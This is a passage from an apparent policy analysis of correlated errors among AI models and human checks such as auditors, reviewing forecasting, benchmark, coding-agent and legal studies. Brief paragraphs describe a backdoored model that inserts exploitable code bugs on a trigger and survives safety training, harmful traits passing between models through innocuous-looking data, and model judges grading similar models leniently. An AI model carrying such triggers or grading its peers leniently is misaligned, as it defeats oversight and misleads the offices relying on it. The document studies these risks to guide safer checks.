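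| Who judged | Task | What counted as right | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters (Diebold and colleagues) | US economic growth | Official figures | 0.80–0.84 |
| Professional forecasters (Diebold and colleagues) | US inflation | Official figures | 0.58–0.65 |
| Lay people (Keck and Tang) | Dates of historical events | Actual dates | 0.16 |
| Lay people (Keck and Tang) | Chances in football matches | Betting odds | 0.90 |
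| Three language models (Spiro) | 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions | Actual outcomes | 0.77 |

### Shared surprise

Some of the correlation between forecasters' errors comes from events that surprise all of them, not from faulty judgement. The economists predicted too much growth as the pandemic recession began because none of them expected a pandemic, and better training would not have told them it was coming.

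The effect can be very large with yes-or-no questions, where the error is the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose two forecasters independently predict events that are as unpredictable as a coin toss, and their guesses scatter around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points. Both errors include the same outcome, whose variance (0.25) is much larger than that of each forecaster's guesses (0.04). The errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasters share no information, method or bias.

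Spiro calculated the models' 0.77 from errors of this kind, so some of it must be shared surprise too, but probably not all. The human forecasters on Metaculus, the prediction website that supplied the questions, had only about half the models' squared error, so a good part of what the models got wrong was foreseeable. Shared surprise is also hard to accept as an explanation for the football result, because Keck and Tang compared people with betting odds, not the final scores.

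Auditors and courts mostly judge things that have already happened. Whether a contract was worth $8 million is settled before auditors examine it, so no later event will surprise them all at once. Their errors should therefore correlate less than economists' do, other things being equal. But a false entry in a database that they all consult would lead them into the same error, much as an unforeseen recession does with economists.

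### Is the human baseline high or low?

There is a decent case that the errors of human staff are correlated enough for AI to make checks more independent. The only professionals with a long record of countable errors make such similar ones that dozens of them are worth fewer than two independent people. Their errors correlate about as strongly as those of the three language models, and more strongly than the earlier illustrations assumed for people. If human checks resemble them, adding models could help much more than those illustrations suggested. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.6 among people and 0.77 among models, three people and three models do better than six people as long as the errors of the two groups correlate below about 0.54. With ρ at 0.8 among people, that limit rises to about 0.81.

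It is uncertain whether real people and models fall under those limits. Spiro compared the topics on which people and models leaned too far towards yes or no. For questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns correlated at 0.87, which suggests that models learned some of their biases from human writing. For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Each correlation is based on only five topics, so neither is a reliable estimate. People and models can also lean the same way on a topic without making errors on the same cases.

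The case that human-staffed checks differ from one another is at least as strong. The economists all answer the same question at the same time from much the same statistics, whereas a newspaper, an auditor and a court usually ask different questions and can gather different evidence. Rival parties also give some checks a strong motive to find what others overlook. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, expects human groups to bring a much greater variety of backgrounds and expertise than groups of models, but accepts that averaging professional forecasts often helps only modestly.

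Human judgments can also be made more varied without AI. Keck and Tang told some participants to answer by intuition within seven seconds, and others to reason carefully with no time limit. On the historical dates, errors correlated at 0.07 within the intuitive group and 0.18 within the analytical group, but at −0.03 between them. The average estimate of 48 people drawn from both groups was wrong by 52 years, compared with 82 for intuitive people alone and 88 for analytical people alone. The mixed group also did better on football and on guessing people's weights from photographs. Nobody has shown that auditors would benefit in the same way, and seven seconds is too short for an audit. Still, an office that wants less correlated mistakes could have two staff members work by different methods, and AI ought to be compared with that option as well as with current practice.

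On balance, the evidence rules out a universal human baseline of 0.1 to 0.3, but it doesn't show that the baseline is high for checks on power. The value for two offices could plausibly be almost anywhere from below zero, when rival parties control them, to 0.8 or more, when they rely on the same faulty source.

### A fair comparison between people and models

Spiro's comparison of the models' 0.77 with a human figure from another task can't show whether models or people are more alike, because results vary widely by task. Among lay people alone, the football and history results differ by more than 0.7. A valid comparison would require people and models to judge the same cases from the same file, each working separately. The cases should concern settled facts, so that events that surprise everyone don't inflate the result. Audit files with planted errors would be suitable.

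Comparisons should use people who hold the job and, where possible, should be between offices rather than individuals. An audit report passes through several reviewers before publication, which may remove one person's oddities but leave the errors that the whole office shares. Two finished reports could therefore be more correlated than two individual auditors' findings, even if the reports are more accurate.

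The comparison should use the AI models that the offices would buy. Testing three different models overstates AI's independence if the offices would all choose the same one, and testing one model against itself understates it if they would choose different ones. Researchers should report how many cases both offices miss as well as the correlation.

Party control can also skew the human baseline. Testing only years when one party runs every check would make it look unusually high, and testing only periods of divided government would make it look low. The cases should therefore include misuse by officials of each party, judged by offices under each party's control.

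## Benchmark measurements: whether different models make different mistakes

The open-weight route depends on whether different models make different mistakes. Researchers can test this by giving hundreds of models the same benchmark questions. Most published comparisons mix open-weight and closed models, so they are better evidence about variety among models in general than about the open-weight route.

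### How researchers measure shared mistakes

One measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. A four-option question has three wrong answers, so models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. Another measure is the error correlation, ρ. If a researcher marks each answer right or wrong, ρ measures how much the models tend to fail on the same questions. If the models give probabilities, the researcher correlates their signed errors (the stated probability minus the outcome), so ρ also depends on the direction and size of each error.

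These measures can lead to opposite conclusions. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) asked five models what $50,000 would grow to in 18 months at 5 percent, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27. ChatGPT-5 gave $53,908.65, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave $53,906.50 and DeepSeek V3.2 gave $53,890.45. If answers are marked only right or wrong, these three models failed together. But if three offices each used a different one of these models and compared answers, they would notice the discrepancy and check again, which they wouldn't do if all three had the same wrong figure.

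Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that covers both problems. It starts with the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compares it with the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

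On four-option questions, if the models are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the agreement expected by chance is $c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)/3$. The first term is the probability that both are right, and the second is the probability that both choose the same wrong answer. Two models that are each right 80 percent of the time would agree on 65 percent of questions by chance. If they agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always give the same answer.

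The full version of κ uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that split 51–49 in opposite directions don't count as completely disagreeing. Without these probabilities, κ equals ρ for two equally accurate models on yes-or-no questions.

### More accurate models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses data from two public leaderboards of exam-style questions. One covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. The newest models the paper names date from late 2024. When two models on the larger leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance (most of its questions had ten options). On the smaller one, the figure was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.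 Every pair of models on the larger leaderboard shared wrong answers more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5 percent of pairs on the smaller one.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture were more likely to make the same mistakes. So were more accurate models, even unrelated ones. On the smaller leaderboard, an average pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions both got wrong. A shared company raised this by only 2 percentage points, but when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate was about 74 percent. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points and a shared architecture 8, while the same increase in accuracy added 5.

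Choosing models with different names does not ensure that they will make different mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of all questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Goel and colleagues, using their own measure, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band.

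In the same study, models also marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41. All nine models used as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. If a ministry drafts its reports with one model, an auditor whose model makes similar mistakes could therefore mark them too leniently, even if the two models come from different companies.

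Using similar models can still be worthwhile if they are accurate enough. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used models to rank real résumés. Firms hired the best candidates when each used a recent model from a different company, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones. But in another simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had instead picked a quarter of the applicants independently at random, 0.3 percent would have got no interview. Some of the applicants the models left out were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is error.

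### Newer models and other tasks

Spiro's forecasting study, run in 2025, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and Gemini's correlated with theirs at 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but that is the limit for any number of models with this average correlation (1/0.77). For three models, the formula gives 1.18.

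Part of that 0.77 correlation comes from outcomes that surprised all three models. But a correlation doesn't capture a bias that all the models share, and all three overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, but leaving out the 27 percent that looked suspicious barely changed the result.

The match Spiro found between people's and models' biases before ChatGPT's release was closest on technology questions, where both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 points. But across the five topics, the match fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.053). Spiro also found no evidence that human forecasters had moved towards the models' answers since ChatGPT's release, beyond what movement towards the truth would explain, but the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting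 an effect as small as the one it estimated.

The models' mistakes look more varied in the ORCA results. Herambourg and colleagues tested five models in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations, and the models got between 45 and 63 percent right. Correlations between pairs of models ran from 0.38 to 0.65, which would make the five equivalent to between 1.4 and 2.0 independent models. Most of the team work at Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the official answers. The marking was strict enough that a body mass index of 31.8 counted as wrong because the official answer was 31.9. One official answer, for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy, is only a rule-of-thumb estimate. About two-thirds of the mistakes were slips in arithmetic or rounding, which models may well share less often than mistakes of judgement.

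Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and open-weight models such as DeepSeek V3.2. On a mix of standard tests, errors correlated at 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different developers. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Changing supplier therefore helps only a little. If two checks each miss 10 percent of cases, lowering the correlation from 0.53 to 0.46 cuts the share of cases that both miss from 5.8 to 5.1 percent.

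Chen also counted joint failures directly, using 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5 percent, roughly two and a half times the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. Seventeen is a small number, and marking errors can greatly affect such counts. An earlier version of Chen's automatic marking had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

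*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) tested the most recent models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. They judged which of two responses was better in 400 cases with a known preferred response. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second set of 300 cases, about the safety of responses, the correlation was 0.60.

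| Source | Models | Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 and 71 models, the newest named from late 2024 | Exam-style questions | Same wrong answer when both err | 0.42 (chance 0.13) and 0.60 (chance 0.33) |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, run in 2025 | Forecasts | Correlation of signed errors | 0.77 |
| Herambourg and colleagues | Five models, October 2025 | Everyday calculations | Correlation of right and wrong | 0.38–0.65 |
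| Chen | 15 models, published June 2026 | Standard tests, then a harder one | Correlation of right and wrong | 0.46, then 0.38 (average of all pairs) |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5, published September 2026 | Judging pairs of responses | Correlation of right and wrong | 0.56 and 0.60 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show whether models are becoming more alike over time. But none of the results is near zero, and no group of models comes close to behaving like the same number of independent judges.

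### Hard questions and faulty answer keys

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that excess agreement between models can appear or nearly disappear depending on the baseline researchers choose. Kim's and Goel's teams both compare real models with hypothetical ones of the same kind that answer independently, and neither baseline accounts for some questions being harder than others.

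Suppose two models answer 100 questions, half easy and half hard. Each gets 10 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones wrong, for 30 mistakes in all, and within each half the two models' mistakes are unrelated. A researcher who knows only that each model is wrong 30 percent of the time would expect both to fail on 9 questions. They both fail on 13, nearly all of them hard. The four extra shared failures look like algorithmic monoculture, and the correlation between the models' errors (ρ) is 0.19. But a researcher who accounts for difficulty would expect 13 shared failures, so the result isn't unusual.

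When Jo and colleagues allowed for this on versions of the same two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank a great deal and became slightly negative for some pairs.

However, researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. Suppose every model in the sample learned about procurement rules from the web, which describes some of them badly. Questions about those rules will look hard, and adjusting for difficulty will hide the models' shared blind spot. Adding a model that learned the rules from official manuals and answers nearly all of these questions correctly would reveal the blind spot.

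When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated. A correlation emerged only as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the smaller leaderboard can't show whether there is a monoculture. On the larger one, models clustered by developer rather than by the subjects they were good at, which Jo and colleagues take as a sign of some real monoculture.

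They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of hidden differences between questions can explain any pattern of shared mistakes. Statistics on existing models can therefore never fully separate mistakes caused by shared blind spots from mistakes on questions that are hard for all the models. Separating them requires changing the models and observing how their mistakes change.

Some wrong answers can also be more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by estimating the chance of a match from how often other models give the same wrong answer to the same question. This is fairer than assuming that every wrong answer is equally likely, but it has the same weakness, because a mistake that all the models share will look like a tempting answer.

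Joint failures matter to the public whatever causes them. If two offices both miss a fraud because it was hard to spot, the fraud still goes unpunished. So the unadjusted ρ is the right figure to compare with the human baseline, as long as people and models judge the same cases. The adjustment is useful for deciding whether a different model would help.

Faulty answer keys are a more serious problem for the unadjusted figures. Suppose two models each err independently on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, and the key is wrong on 3 percent. When the key is wrong, both models will usually give the true answer, and the researcher will mark both wrong. The measured ρ is then 0.33, although the models' real mistakes are unrelated. For two models that err on 35 percent of questions, the same faulty key produces a ρ of only 0.01.

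This could explain part of the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. It probably can't explain all of it, because the trend also appears on tests where good models got about half the questions wrong, and a few errors in the key would make little difference there. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, reversing up to 10 percent of the reference answers at random raised the average correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. But that check used ten weaker judges, whose average correlation would probably change little anyway. Errors in the reference answers could have a larger effect on the 0.56 correlation among the three strongest models.

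### Where the similarity comes from

Sharing a company or architecture explains only some of this agreement. On Kim and colleagues' larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy that shared both would give the same wrong answer on about 54 percent of the questions both got wrong, compared with about 40 percent for a pair that shared neither. Chance agreement is 13 percent, so roughly two-thirds of the excess over chance remained without either tie.

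Spiro suggests three causes: the models learn from much the same public web text, go through similar training on human preferences, and share a basic design, the transformer. Some evidence counts against the last two as full explanations. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different design, Mamba, may not be enough to make models more diverse. They did find that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, training three small models further on preferences slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.17 to 0.15. Shared text is the most plausible remaining cause, though nobody has isolated its effect in large models.

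Developers also train models on other models' output, which can pass knowledge from one company's model to another's. Goel and colleagues trained larger "student" models on answers from smaller "teachers", and trained another version of each student on the true answers. Some test questions were answered correctly by the teacher but incorrectly by the student trained on true answers. The student trained on the teacher's answers got 42 percent of these right, so it had picked up something particular to its teacher. A teacher's mistakes seem likely to spread in the same way.

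### What open weights add

An open-weight model gives an office a real choice of supplier. The office can also freeze the version it uses, which helps with error independence as well as control. It could run its own model and a neighbouring check's model on a few hundred old cases with known answers, count the cases both get wrong, and rely on that count until either body changes its model. With a hosted model, an update by the supplier can make the count out of date immediately. Inspecting an open-weight model is of limited help, because the weights alone don't show what text it learned from.

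The most encouraging result for open-weight models comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, which found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models (the most capable ones available) and those of five small open-weight models. But the small models, which date from 2024, answered only 66 percent of two-option questions correctly, and a model that often guesses will make errors that correlate weakly with those of other models.

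Take a frontier model that is wrong in 8 cases out of 100 and add a second model that raises an alarm whenever it disagrees. With the reported accuracies and correlations:

- A small open-weight model that is wrong in 34 cases catches about 4.4 of the 8 mistakes, and raises about 30 false alarms.
- Another frontier model, also wrong in 8 cases, catches about 3.2 of them, and raises about 3.2 false alarms.

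A coin toss would catch 4 of the 8 mistakes and raise 46 false alarms. The small model does better, but few offices could investigate 30 false alarms for every 4 real ones. Larger open-weight models would raise fewer false alarms, but if the general trend holds, their mistakes would also be more like those of the frontier models.

Models that seem different may also share a base model. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks which models people build on when they publish adapted versions, such as fine-tuned ones. The share of new versions based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. If five checks each picked a new adapted model at random, there would be an 82 percent chance that at least three would use one based on Qwen. But real offices wouldn't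 choose at random, Qwen itself comes in many versions, and these figures count what people publish, not what institutions use.

Adapted versions also make up a large share of downloads. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21 percent of downloads of open models, and models trained further on large amounts of general text account for another 16 percent. About 7 percent of downloads are of models adapted two or more times. An office that wants a model unlike its neighbour's would have to trace both back through any such adaptations to their base models. It would also have to test both on the same cases, because tracing would not have flagged text-unicorn and Palmyra, which had no known link.

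## Engineering experiments: tuned models and mixed ensembles

Two models with the same base can make different mistakes, because later training can change them in different ways. Leaderboards are a poor guide to how much their mistakes differ, since nobody controls what the models on them have in common. In engineering experiments, researchers control this by adapting one base in several ways or combining different models in a group, and then count the cases where the models fail together.

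### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

Developers train a large base model on trillions of words, while an audit office might have ten thousand reports for fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning slightly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the reports well, and most of what the base model learned stays in place. Many offices would use a method that takes less computation, such as low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Two versions tuned on different archives should therefore differ most on cases that resemble the archives and least on cases unlike them. That is a problem for a check on power, because officials who hide misuse have a reason to do it in a new way.

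The best-known experiment on shared components is *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues. They measured how often every system in a group failed the same person, and divided that rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Training the systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same base model gave mixed results for both images and language, which depended heavily on how the base model was adapted. Cohen and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that shared components cause shared failures, but it supports this more strongly for shared data than for a shared base model. The systems with a common base also did different tasks, whereas two checks on power may judge the same document, so their mistakes could overlap more.

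Some behaviour in a base model survives further training. Ghanem describes a preprint by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to insert exploitable bugs into code whenever a trigger appeared. The model kept doing so after later safety training. Anyone who planted such a behaviour in a popular base model could affect every office that tuned it, and the offices' own files would probably not contain the trigger.

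Models built on the same base model can also pass traits to each other through training data that looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a "student" model on those numbers, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent, although the data never mentioned animals. Harmful tendencies passed on the same way, even after the researchers filtered the numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models.

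An audit office might well use a model to write practice cases or summarise old files, then tune its own model on the results. If both models share a base, the office's model could pick up a quirk that nobody reading the material would notice. If a ministry supplied the material, the office's model could pick up a quirk from the ministry's own model. Nobody seems to have tested whether blind spots for fraud can pass between models the way a preference for owls can, but generating the material with a model that has a different base is an easy precaution.

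### Partisan versions and office habits

Tuning can make versions of one base model fail on different cases, and the clearest demonstration comes from politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of a small language model on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media, then taught each copy to detect misinformation. The copies were better at catching misinformation from outlets of the opposite leaning, and they split in a similar way when detecting hate speech against different groups. This is close to what Littlewood and Miller's theory requires, since the cases that were hard for one version were easier for the other.

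The same result supports the main objection to tuning, that a model tuned on an institution's own files will reproduce the institution's partisanship and habits. If inspectors have always approved a certain kind of invoice without scrutiny, their files mark it as acceptable, and a model trained on those files will learn to do the same. The objection seems right about what the model learns, but how much harm follows depends on whether other checks have the same habit.

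Suppose the staff in each of two offices miss 10 percent of misuse out of habit. Each office replaces its staff with a model that copies their habits. The base model also has a blind spot, unrelated to those habits, that covers another 5 percent of cases.

- If the offices have unrelated habits and tune the same base, both miss 6.0 percent of misuse. Their staff would both have missed only 1 percent.
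- If they have unrelated habits and tune bases with unrelated blind spots, both miss 2.1 percent.
- If they have the same habits and tune the same base, both miss 14.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for their staff.

Replacing staff with models that copy them is worse than keeping the staff in all three cases, because the models have the base model's blind spot as well as the staff's habits. Tuning helps only if it removes those habits. If it removed them completely from two offices with the same habits, the share of misuse that both offices miss would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent, which is the share the common base model still misses. Where the staff's habits were unrelated, the same perfect tuning would raise that share from 1 percent to 5 percent. Tuning from a common base is therefore most likely to help where a lot of misuse gets past both human offices.

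An office could try to remove its own habits from a model by training it on proven outcomes, such as court findings or recovered money, instead of the office's past verdicts. But an auditor has proven outcomes only for contracts that somebody decided to examine. If nobody examined contracts below a certain size, the files contain no proven fraud among them, and the model may learn that small contracts are clean. Examining a few randomly chosen contracts each year would fill some of the gap and provide test cases chosen independently of the office's suspicions.

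### Training models to fail differently

Some training methods also make several models less likely to fail together. Cohen and colleagues' work is theoretical and covers simple yes-or-no classifiers rather than language models, but it shows which kinds of joint failure an office could hope to reduce.

One method relies on a property called replicability. A learning procedure is replicable if it nearly always produces the same model from two different samples of data when its random settings, such as the starting weights, are the same. Its mistakes then depend mostly on those settings rather than on the sample, so training again with new settings can fix them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of every run making such a mistake on a given case shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. If a single run fails 20 percent of the time purely because of its settings, three runs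 all fail 0.8 percent of the time. Replicability allows this variation between runs because it requires matching models only when the settings match.

Another method is to divide the data and train one model on each part. With two models trained on separate halves, the average rate at which both err together can fall faster as data accumulates than the worst-case error of a single model trained on all of it. But an office that fine-tunes models can divide only its own files, so both models still start from a base trained on the same public text. Neither method can supply information missing from both the base and the files.

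Separate archives are also less valuable than they look. If a type of fraud again makes up one case in a thousand, an office with a thousand files may well have no example of it, but the chance that five such offices all have none is only 0.7 percent. Pooling their files would leave the same 0.7 percent chance of having no example, but every office could learn from any example in the pool. Pooling is therefore the better way to deal with missing examples, but it also spreads wrong labels. If one office has for years recorded a type of false invoice as genuine, all five models would train on that error. The offices might do best to share cases with proven outcomes but not their routine verdicts.

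### Two experiments with the same program

The best experimental evidence on whether people who work separately make different mistakes comes from software. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Nine students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and their instructors told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests differed for each program so that they would not filter out a fault that many programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a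 trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the inputs. But Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only 127 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

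The students had about as much formal independence as anybody could arrange, but distance between the teams did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Another Virginia program failed only 71 times, and two of the Irvine programs also failed on all 71 of those inputs.

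About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but can give wrong answers at borderline values when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed a weak grasp of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification, which they had cleaned up with the help of an earlier experiment. They also suggested that testing might remove mistakes unique to one programmer but leave misconceptions that many share.

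Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used 23 models inside five commercial and open-source tools, and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. The agents got no chance to fix the other 21, as Shape of Code points out.

| | Knight and Leveson (27 programs by students) | Ron and colleagues (48 programs by agents) |
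|---|---|---|
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | 127 | 115 |

The most common mistake was again geometrical. Two of the specification's fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Ron and colleagues attribute the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. "Hard" fits this mistake better, since they describe a wrong shortcut and no unclear wording. Two other conditions, about angles, do seem to have been ambiguous.

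Changing the language or the tool did not remove the overlap in failures. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and had each failed at least once. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Both studies report a test statistic, $z$, which measures how far the number of joint failures exceeds the expected number. It was 100.5 in 1986 and 29.2 in 2026, which might suggest that agents' mistakes are much less alike than students'. It doesn't show that. If $K$ is the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed, and $\mu$ is the number expected under independence, then for rare failures

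$$z \approx \frac{K - \mu}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

So $z$ depends heavily on $\mu$, which depends on how many programs there are and how often each one fails. In the 2026 study, the Pascal, Python and Rust programs each had 419 joint failures, but their $z$ values were 253, 81 and 187, all far above the 29 for the whole group. The Pascal value was about three times the Python value because the Pascal programs failed less often individually, so independence predicted fewer joint failures, not because they were three times as alike.

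The ratio of observed to expected joint failures, 9.9 in 1986 and 3.7 in 2026, is easier to interpret, but one bad program can distort it too. The worst program in the 2026 study accounts for more than half of that study's failures. Without it, the expected number of joint failures would fall from 115 to about 31, and at least 419 observed ones would remain, giving a ratio of at least 13. The 1986 study also had one very bad program, and removing it would change that ratio as well. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the agents or the students were more alike.

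### What a majority vote repairs

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took each group's majority answer. The mean number of failures dropped from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. They call this the strongest evidence to date that the method is useful with coding agents.

The improvement is real, but most of it has little to do with shared mistakes. A majority of three can fail only on inputs where at least two programs fail, and there were only 429 of these. So at least 10,040 of the worst program's 10,469 failures were on inputs that every other program handled correctly, and any two of the others would outvote it there. These failures contributed 209 to the mean of 387, so removing them accounts for about four-fifths of the fall. Simply discarding the worst program would have lowered the mean to 173.

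Voting did little against the shared mistake. The published totals fit a simple model in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. In that model, a program picked at random has a 37.5 percent chance of failing on those inputs. A majority vote of three randomly picked programs has a 31 percent chance, since it fails whenever at least two of them do.

The result is very different if the three programs must agree. All three belong to the group only 4.7 percent of the time. In every other combination that includes a faulty program, at least one of the three gives a different answer, which somebody could investigate. Three programs fail on about 1,160 inputs between them on average, so people would have to examine at most about one input in a thousand.

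Engineers were already building such systems when the first experiment took place. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between their outputs turned the signals red. The two programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 disconnected if their outputs differed too much, and the crew could then land by other means. Checks on power usually have a similar safe fallback. For example, an auditor who isn't sure can delay the report.

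### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Legal questions are closer to the work of real checks, and models disagree about them far more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions reviewed by legal experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5 percent right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 percent. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

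Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, and it was no improvement on the best model. But the vote did better than 11 of the 15 models and beat the average model by about 10 percentage points. An office that doesn't know which model is best would therefore gain from a vote, while one with reliable test cases would do better to find the best model and use it. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would have been right about 98 percent of the time, so shared mistakes removed most of the gain a vote could have produced.

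At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group as a whole contains the knowledge needed to answer, even though no vote can recover it. The figure is much weaker evidence than it seems, because each question had four options, and fifteen people guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on 98.7 percent of the questions. By a stricter count, at least four models were right on 278 of the 305 questions, or 91 percent, which is about the same as the best single model's score.

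Some of the shared failures had nothing to do with how the models learned. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a court ruling too recent to be in the models' training data. One question had an answer option that contradicted itself. Adding a sixteenth model would not have helped with any of these four questions, though supplying the resolution and the ruling might have helped with the first three.

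### A different family that brought no independence

Offices that want variety will probably begin by choosing models from different developers. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested whether this works when every model reads the same evidence. They gave each model 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, along with the fact-checkers' evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. For each claim, the model had to answer "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence" or "not enough information".

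The models were Qwen 3.5 in two sizes (9 and 27 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 4, and a Nemotron model from Nvidia. Pavlíček and colleagues measured overlap with κ, calculated only from whether each answer was right or wrong. It was 0.78 between the larger Qwen and Gemma, but only 0.52 between the two sizes of Qwen. The larger Qwen and Gemma both got 124 claims wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 115 of them.

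One claim shows why. It named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and said they had been sentenced to eight months in jail. The evidence confirmed the sentence but didn't name the men. The small Qwen accepted the claim, as the fact-checkers had, while the larger Qwen and Gemma answered that there was not enough information. The larger models did this so often that they got fewer claims right than the small one (156 and 157, compared with 186). Much of their shared error therefore came from strictness, which some auditors might prefer. The error may also partly reflect the instructions, which Pavlíček and colleagues had developed with the small model.

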